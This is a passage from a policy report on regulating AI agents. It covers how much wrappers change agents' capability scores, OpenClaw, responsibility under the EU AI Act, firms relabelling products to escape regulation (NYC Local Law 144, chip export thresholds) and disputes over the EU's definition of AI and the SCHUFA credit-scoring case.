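The second model probably makes the product safer. But it might also bring the product under a rule on "agentic AI" for the first time, if the rule reserves that term for systems of several agents, as the European Data Protection Supervisor does. The retailer would then take on new duties because it had added a safety check.

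Under EU law, providers of models with systemic risk must consider how others might use those models in agents, according to the European Commission. The retailer's model is below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so its developer has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model individually.

### How much the wrapper changes performance

A trigger based on tested capability depends on the wrapper that the tester uses. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected results in which only the wrapper changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent with a standard wrapper and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own wrapper, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models that all used the standard wrapper. A law covering models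 that solve at least half of these tasks would therefore apply to Opus 4.5 if it were tested with Claude Code, but not with the standard wrapper.

These figures come from public leaderboards, where testers may differ in other ways too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran a more controlled comparison and registered its predictions in advance. Five models answered questions that require web browsing and file reading, each with three wrappers: a simple loop, a design that plans first and then acts, and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst wrapper for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were left out, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The simple loop also had different tools, which may explain part of the gaps.

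Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their wrappers, but the results did not support this. Older results had suggested such a trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on coding tasks varied by 20 points between wrappers, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by about 4. That comparison is weaker evidence than Starace's because it combines two versions of Opus and uses fewer wrappers for them.

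Other recent tests found much smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, removed or repaired 480 faulty tasks in the original test and ran three open-weight models with three wrappers each. The choice of wrapper explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, which evaluates advanced AI, compared the length of the tasks that models could complete with different wrappers. It found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general-purpose wrappers. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's wrapper 50.7 percent of the time, about what a coin toss would give.

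| Source | Test | Model | Worst wrapper | Best wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | 12% | 46% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Coding tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% |
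| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |

These findings can be reconciled. A model that solves 96 percent of the tasks can gain at most 4 percentage points from a better wrapper. The largest gaps also tend to involve a wrapper that suits the model or the task badly, whereas METR compared wrappers that all worked well. The wrapper's effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings remain when the wrapper changes, and its estimates range from 0.15 on one web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results.

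The wrapper can also change what an agent costs to run. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one of Dan and colleagues' wrappers and 2.6 million with another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases, a specialised wrapper reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the price. A regulator might care because users can run more agents for the same money if each one is cheaper.

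Gundlach and colleagues advise people who compile leaderboards to find a system's maximum capability by running the model with several wrappers and taking the best result. That approach seems right for a capability threshold. But someone may publish a better wrapper a month later, and the model would then cross the threshold without any action by its developer.

All these studies compare one wrapper with another. Going from no wrapper to a simple one makes a much bigger difference, since a model without tools cannot edit a file. One of Dan and colleagues' wrappers gives the model only one tool, for running commands, and GLM-5.3 solved 95.6 percent of the tasks with that wrapper. A rule aimed only at elaborate or expensive agent software would therefore miss very capable agents.

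### OpenClaw

In early 2026, OpenClaw, a wrapper from outside the large AI companies, became popular enough for governments and model companies to react to it. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes it as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to an outside language model. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025. Within four months, more than 325,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked it as a favourite, according to Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026). Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project moved to an independent foundation.

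OpenClaw fits badly into most of the categories discussed so far. It is a wrapper without a model of its own, so it has no training compute to measure. It also has no fixed job, and its behaviour depends on the model and permissions that each user chooses.

Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw by name in specific workplaces. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones.

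Everyone else received advice about settings. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw runs with high system privileges and has weak default security, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw* (2026) records. A vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. The recommendations include installing official updates, limiting the software's exposure to the internet and giving it only the privileges it needs. This advice would apply equally to any other wrapper with the same privileges, whereas a ban on OpenClaw does not cover rival products.

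Anthropic treated wrappers differently depending on who had made them. From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered "third-party harnesses like OpenClaw", according to an email quoted in InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026). Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the increase at up to 50 times some users' previous monthly spending. This was a billing decision, so it is little evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thought OpenClaw was.

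Google seems to have gone further, though the evidence is a customer's complaint on its developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*. The customer wrote that Google had locked out paying subscribers who used the wrapper, without warning, while the model companies Kimi and MiniMax were advertising that their products worked with it.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

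The European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some kind of interface. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The following April, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

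A firm that changes someone else's model can become the provider of the changed model. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a firm would have to use more than about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which few firms could afford. Adding a wrapper involves no training, so under this test the original developer remains the model's provider even if the wrapper turns a chatbot into a powerful agent.

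The wrapper does affect who is responsible for the system. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer who takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop built with LangChain, a toolkit for making agents, and gives it access to a live database. They argue that the Act's distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds in this case, and that the Act doesn't make clear who is liable for what the agent does.

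A firm might build an agent for its own use from a model that another developer released with open weights. In doing so, the firm develops an AI system. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if nobody else uses it. Nannini and colleagues note that one firm can be both provider and deployer, as this firm is. It has few duties if the agent updates stock levels, but if the agent ranks job applicants, the firm will have all the duties of a high-risk provider once they start to apply. Running the model in a loop and giving it database access do not change these duties.

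Osmond and Jego have a stronger case about liability. If the agent deletes the database, the cause might be the model, the loop, the permissions or a combination of them, and knowing that the firm is the provider does not settle who should pay. The firm may also be unable to find out what went wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem: the law gives duties to one firm and relies on others to disclose the information it needs, and agents widen the existing information gaps between these firms.

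Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that starts from a finished system takes over as its provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. A retailer that buys an assistant to answer policy questions and then uses it to rank job applicants meets the third condition.

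Under the European Union's current rules, set out in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but has to cooperate with the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

These duties disappear if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This may be fair to a seller whose customer ignored its instructions, and it should discourage customers from doing so. But it also gives every seller a reason to include such a statement, even if it expects customers to ignore it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a bare disclaimer is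 not enough for a system sold as broadly useful, which limits this tactic.

Who makes the wrapper can also affect which authority supervises the agent. The preamble to the European Union's amending law gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group made both, with some exceptions. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise Anthropic for a product like Claude Code. If a retailer builds a similar agent on the same Claude model, a national authority supervises the retailer, while the AI Office still supervises Anthropic for the model. If the authorities have different skills or priorities, they could treat the two agents differently even though the agents use the same model and have nearly the same abilities.

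### Systems of many small models

Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that these systems' capabilities and risks come increasingly from the combination. A training-compute threshold applies to each model separately, so a system made only of small models can stay below it no matter how many it contains.

Adding up the training compute of every model in a system would not help much. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a wrapper meant to let open models with 2 or 4 billion parameters complete real tasks on an ordinary Windows computer. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so a system could contain 27 different models of this size and stay below the 10^25 threshold. If a system instead contained a thousand copies of one model, the regulator would have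 to decide how to count them. Counting the training once would give the same total as a single small model, while counting it for every copy would put any popular chatbot over the threshold, because its provider runs many copies to serve its customers.

There is little evidence so far that combining many weak models produces a strong one. Starace's design with a planner, an actor and a rater did better than the simple loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a separate search agent raised various models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points. This small gain was enough to change the order of two competing models.

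A better wrapper doesn't fully make up for a weaker model. On the 51 hardest tasks in Dan and colleagues' test, Inkling solved 32 with its best wrapper, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved 41 and 43 with their worst. But for harms that take little skill, the number of agents may matter more than their ability. A thousand small agents could send many fraudulent emails.

Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents' work. This would make it easier to assess a system of small models as a whole, since an inspector could learn from one program how many agents there are and what each may do. It would work less well when agents from different companies interact, because no single program coordinates them.

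### Tool suppliers

Other companies may supply the search tool and the database connection in the retailer's agent, and their obligations to the retailer depend mainly on contracts. For high-risk systems, the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

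This requirement applies only to high-risk systems. As long as the retailer's agent only updates addresses, the company that supplies its database tool doesn't have to tell the retailer anything under this rule, even if a fault in the tool could wipe the records.

The requirement also exempts suppliers who offer tools other than general-purpose models to the public under a free and open-source licence. In Osmond and Jego's example, if the agent did high-risk work, the developer of the open-weight model would need a written agreement with the firm, but the makers of LangChain's open-source loop would not. It is hard to see how the developer could make such agreements with everyone who downloads its model. The exemption protects volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing their work. But it also means someone who publishes a free add-on for OpenClaw need not promise help to a firm that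 uses it in a hiring agent.

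## How do firms leave a category by relabelling?

Firms relabel a product when they take it out of a regulated category by changing its name, description or a minor feature, while leaving the risk unchanged. A change that removes the risk, such as taking the ranking of applicants out of a hiring assistant, isn't relabelling. A firm can relabel a product without lying, since its lawyers may sincerely believe that the new description puts the product outside the rule.

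### The incentive

A firm that considers only money will relabel when

R + p × F < C

where R is the cost of relabelling, p is the chance that an authority rejects the new label and imposes a fine, F is the fine, and C is the cost of complying.

In an illustrative example, the provider of a hiring assistant would pay $200,000 to comply. Relabelling the product would cost $20,000 in legal fees and rewritten manuals, and the provider estimates a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected cost of relabelling is therefore 20,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $120,000, which is $80,000 less than complying. Complying becomes cheaper if the chance of a fine rises above 18 percent or the fine rises above $1.8 million.

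The cost of relabelling includes lost sales. If the provider had to drop a feature that earns it $150,000, the total cost would rise to $270,000 and it would do better to comply. A category that is expensive to leave can therefore keep firms complying even when fines are low and inspections rare.

### Typical moves

When controls depend on how a system is built, firms usually redesign the product to fall just below a technical threshold. A developer facing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24, using 1 percent less compute and losing almost none of the model's ability.

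If controls depend on a system's role, a firm can leave the category by rewriting the system's stated purpose. For example, it can rename "candidate ranking" to "candidate insights" and forbid customers, in its terms of service, to base hiring decisions on it. MLex's *How AI’s Intended Purpose Could Define Companies’ EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers of general-purpose systems have already added licence terms that forbid high-risk uses. Such a term does little to limit use unless the provider enforces it.

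A firm can also appoint a human who makes the decisions in name only. Suppose a recruiter has to approve every rejection and receives 300 an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. A rule that covers only fully automated decisions might no longer apply, although the software still decides nearly every case.

A firm can avoid a behaviour-based trigger by splitting the activity into smaller units. If a rule pauses any hiring assistant that has sent 50 rejections, an employer can run ten copies that send 49 each, sending 490 rejections in total without any copy being paused.

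### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, employers using a tool select 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio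 that low may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on how the employer uses it. To be covered, the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two shops buy the same hiring software. One gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and the interview and past experience 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. The two shops would often choose the same people, and an applicant has no way of knowing which kind she has applied to.

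The definition also includes a technical requirement that a computer at least partly determine the inputs and their weights. If a manager sets every weight by hand, the law does not cover the formula, however unfair it is.

The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

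The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits, so the share of comparable employers with published audits may be even lower. But the list over-represented firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law or relabelled anything. Some may not have used such software, some may not have heard of the law, and some may have decided that it did not cover them. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

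Some employers probably hid unfavourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test, though a count of tools is not directly comparable with a count of ratios. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The researchers knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

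The law also changed some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Others may have given the software's score less weight, which is more than relabelling if human judgement then plays a larger part in the decision.

More audits appeared later. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected 116 that were public by early November 2024. Nobody knows how many there should have been, so the increase doesn't show whether compliance improved.

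The fines gave employers little reason to be cautious. They run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. It could be higher, because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. Suppose an audit and the lawsuits it might invite have an expected cost of $50,000. An employer that considered only money would then comply if it thought the chance of the $547,500 fine was above about 9 percent.

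Until at least mid-2025 the real chance was probably much lower. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that it had received few complaints. She also said that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

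In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

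All 32 companies had published an audit, so they had at least acted as if the law covered them. The review therefore shows how badly the department checked companies that published audits, but it provides no evidence about companies that had decided they were exempt.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because non-compliance with this law leaves almost no evidence. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a firm that offers help with such audits, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The department declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, so an employer that wrongly considered itself exempt would still have been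 fairly unlikely to be caught.

The odds may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Chips designed to the limit

American export controls on AI chips show how firms respond to a technical threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

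Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link speed of 400. It then made the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia had to lower only one of the two numbers.

The department dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 and added a measure of density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit by using more small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the new limits.

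| Rule | Chips it controlled | Nvidia's chip for China | The chip's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of at least 4,800 and link speed of at least 600 | A800 | Score 4,992, link speed 400 |
| October 2023, upper tier | Score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | H20 | Score 2,368, density about 2.9 |
| October 2023, lower tier | Score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2 | H20 | Score 2,368, density about 2.9 |

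Calling this relabelling is only partly fair. The A800 was worse than the A100 for training very large models across many chips, and the H20 had a much lower processing score than the H100, so the rules achieved part of their purpose. Firms can also use a published threshold to work out what they may sell. But the H20 moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which makes a chip good at running finished models, and the 2023 rule did not measure memory speed.

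In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 anyway. Nvidia announced that this would cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence, but Nvidia's H200 falls within these limits, even though its score is more than six times that of the H20. The department had added memory bandwidth to its criteria but greatly relaxed its limit on processing power.

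### The EU's answers

The EU also relies on firms to classify their own products. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, the provider judges whether a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk category. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must document this assessment before putting the system on the market or into service.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database, even though it claims to be exempt from the other high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus kept this duty but simplified the process, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. An authority can therefore look up who has claimed the exemption and ask to see the reasoning. New York has no such list of employers that consider themselves exempt.

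The register misses an important group, the providers that describe their product as something general, such as an office assistant. Only a provider whose system has a listed use needs the exemption, so these providers have nothing to register. Changing a product's stated purpose is probably the easiest way to leave the category, and it can also keep the product out of the register.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider cannot keep a broadly marketed system out of the category just by adding a disclaimer. Regulators would check the terms of service against the provider's other documents, and any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of them.

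Suppose a general assistant's terms forbid its use in recruitment, but the provider's website quotes a personnel manager praising it for sorting CVs. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk. To leave the category, the provider would have to remove the testimonial, repeat the exclusion wherever it describes the product and stop selling to recruiters. This makes relabelling more expensive, because the provider loses customers as well as paying legal fees.

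Customers could still paste CVs into the assistant. The European Commission's draft distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment could therefore stay outside the category even if it expects some customers to ignore the exclusion. An employer that ignores it may then take on the provider's duties.

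The guidelines may still change. DLA Piper's overview, which covers the law after the Omnibus took effect in late July, still lists them as a draft. The high-risk duties do not yet apply either, so there is no enforcement record from which to judge how well the rules work.

### What the remedies cost honest firms

Legislatures can discourage relabelling by increasing the fine, but an honest firm that misjudges an unclear boundary then faces the larger fine too. The alternatives make relabelling harder or more likely to fail, but each makes the law less certain in some way.

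One response to relabelling is to judge substance over form, as courts have long done in tax cases. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court disregarded a corporate reorganisation that followed the wording of the tax code but had no business purpose. A regulator applying the same approach to agents would ignore the phrase "candidate insights" and check whether managers reject the people at the bottom of the list. A firm could then leave the category only by making a real change to the product or its use.

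The drawback is that honest firms can no longer rely fully on the written rule. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet published figures and then learned that it needed a licence anyway. Whatever Nvidia's motives, a firm that had chosen the same figures for ordinary commercial reasons would have faced the same unexpected requirement. Authorities can reduce this uncertainty by answering questions in advance. The European Commission's draft refers providers in doubt to a service desk and to national authorities, though firms can rely less on an informal answer than on a binding one.

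A rule against splitting can be limited to splitting done to avoid the rule. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to break up a transaction in order to avoid the report. A shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it earns commits no offence. Honest firms can still rely on the $10,000 threshold, but prosecutors have to prove that a transaction was split to avoid the report.

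The European Commission treats linked agents as one system, whatever the purpose of splitting them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this covers even agents that only supply data to a decision-making system. Such a rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on purpose, but a firm that supplies one small agent may not know how the rule applies to it until it learns what its customer has connected the agent to.

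*Null Compliance* suggests a simpler fix for New York, which is to cover every system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. The study describes this as tying the law to the system's purpose, although the proposed test concerns the system's output. Employers would be more certain whether the law applied to them, because they would no longer have to work out whether a score counted for more than an interview. But the law would be too broad, because an employer that barely looked at the score would need the same audit as one that relied on it completely. Employers would also lose a reason to rely on scores less.

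A rule based on foreseeable use would make providers responsible for what customers are likely to do, even if the provider has issued a disclaimer that everyone expects customers to ignore. The rule suits products with few plausible uses, since the maker of a CV-reading tool can easily foresee recruitment. The maker of a general assistant can foresee almost any use, so an honest provider could never be sure that it had excluded enough. The European Commission's draft takes a middle position, in which foreseeable uses are considered where the provider has not consistently excluded them.

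The law can also place the burden of proof on the firm. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, unless the provider has clearly excluded those purposes in all the relevant documents. It warns that this "may set a high bar", because many providers advertise their general systems for personnel work or legal research. An honest provider can fail to meet it because an old brochure contradicts its current policy.

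Reversing the burden of proof in New York would remove much of the doubt about which employers are exempt. An employer would have to show how much weight it gives the software, which it knows and an applicant doesn't. But employers clearly outside the law would have to prepare evidence too. If each of the 373 employers without a published audit spent $2,000 on a statement, the total would be $746,000, and many of them may not use such software. The city could limit the cost by accepting a one-line declaration from employers that use none.

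Registration creates the least uncertainty for honest firms because it doesn't change the category's boundary. A firm still decides whether it is exempt, but it must declare the exemption where an authority can see it. The main drawbacks are some paperwork and the risk of drawing attention to a borderline judgement made in good faith.

A register of exemptions does little unless someone checks the entries and can recognise false ones. New York's department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and missed at least 16 of the 17 potential violations that the comptroller found. In the illustrative case of the hiring assistant, suppose an authority inspects one registered exemption in five and recognises half of the false ones. The chance of a fine is then 10 percent, and relabelling still saves the provider $80,000. The authority would have to inspect more than 36 percent of the entries,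 or get better at recognising false ones, to make complying cheaper than relabelling.

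## What do disputes over existing AI categories teach?

An authority can recognise a false claim to an exemption only if it knows what the category covers. Legislatures, courts and regulators have spent years arguing over the boundaries of categories that apply to AI. The disputes below concern the EU's definition of AI, German credit scores, Tesla's driving software, a shopping agent and software that advises doctors.

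### The EU's definition of AI

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined an AI system mainly by technique. Software counted if its developers had used at least one method listed in an annex and it produced outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals that people had set. The annex covered machine learning, approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. The Commission could update the list as technology changed.

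Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, points out that researchers have no agreed classification of AI techniques. This can make a list of techniques hard to apply, even though developers know which ones they have used. Researchers don't agree on a definition of AI either. One of them, Oliviero Stock, once said that a hundred researchers would give a hundred different definitions. The annex's third group caused particular trouble because it included statistical methods that offices had used for decades, so a shop that estimated next month's sales with a standard formula might have counted as running an AI system.

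In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed dropping the statistical group. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed dropping the whole list and using wording close to that of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The final Act of 2024 has no list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

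Most parts of the definition exclude very little software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system has enough autonomy if a person types in the input and the system produces the output by itself. A system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning after release. That leaves the word "infers" to separate AI from other software.

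The guidelines explain "infers" by returning to techniques. A system infers if its developers built it with machine learning or with approaches based on logic and knowledge, which were the first two groups in the 2021 annex. The legislature removed the list from the definition but named these two groups in the Act's preamble, and the guidelines describe them at length. The EU definition therefore still depends on how a system is built, although its wording no longer makes that obvious.

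Because the guidelines connect inference to how developers build a system, identical programs can be classified differently. Suppose a program ranks job applicants by giving experience 60 percent of the weight and a test 40 percent. If a manager chose these weights, the program follows human rules and is not AI. If software learned the same weights from past hiring decisions, the program may be AI, even though it ranks the applicants in the same order.

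The guidelines also exclude four kinds of system that might otherwise seem to qualify.

| Excluded kind | Example | Reason for excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Improved mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation | It makes an established method faster |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers | It follows fixed instructions |
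| Classical heuristics | A chess program that scores positions by preset rules | It does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule can perform as well |

Some of these exclusions conflict with other parts of the document. The guidelines list search methods among the techniques that make software AI, but the excluded chess program works by searching through moves. The guidelines also call early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI, then mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" a few pages later. A developer of diagnostic software could cite one passage or the other, depending on whether it wanted its product classified as AI.

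The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance. It covers every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this could exempt a large neural network that forecasts a shop's sales no better than an average would. The developer might have to build both and compare them to find out whether the exclusion applies. The guidelines also treat long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing, which favours older methods whether or not they are safer.

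The European Commission says that no exhaustive list of included or excluded systems is possible, and that nobody should apply the AI Act's definition of an AI system mechanically. This uncertainty has little effect on most firms, because the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. It matters for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Many lenders calculate credit scores by logistic regression, a statistical method that turns facts about a person into a probability. The Commission's guidelines mention logistic regression in the exclusion for optimisation, but it is unclear whether this exempts credit scores. If it does, the Act would not apply to them.

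### A credit score as a decision

The GDPR applies to credit scores whatever method produces them. Article 22 generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The main exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned who makes the decision when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

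A woman whom the court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, gave the lender a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation of its method, but refused to say how it weighted the data, calling that a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

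SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. This would have left OQ with no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to the refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice therefore considered the score's practical effect on people.

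The ruling partly replaces a test of roles with a test of the customer's conduct. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. The first refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, and the second refuses 40. SCHUFA's calculation is probably a decision when it serves the first bank but probably not when it serves the second. SCHUFA can't find out how heavily a bank relies on the scores by inspecting its own software. It has to ask the banks, which may prefer to say they use their own judgement. The court also gave no figure for how much reliance is "strong".

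SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. The German government drafted a law in 2024 to give credit scoring a clearer legal basis, but parliament had not passed it by the 2025 election. The Court of Justice then strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, an authority or court must see the information and weigh both sides' interests.

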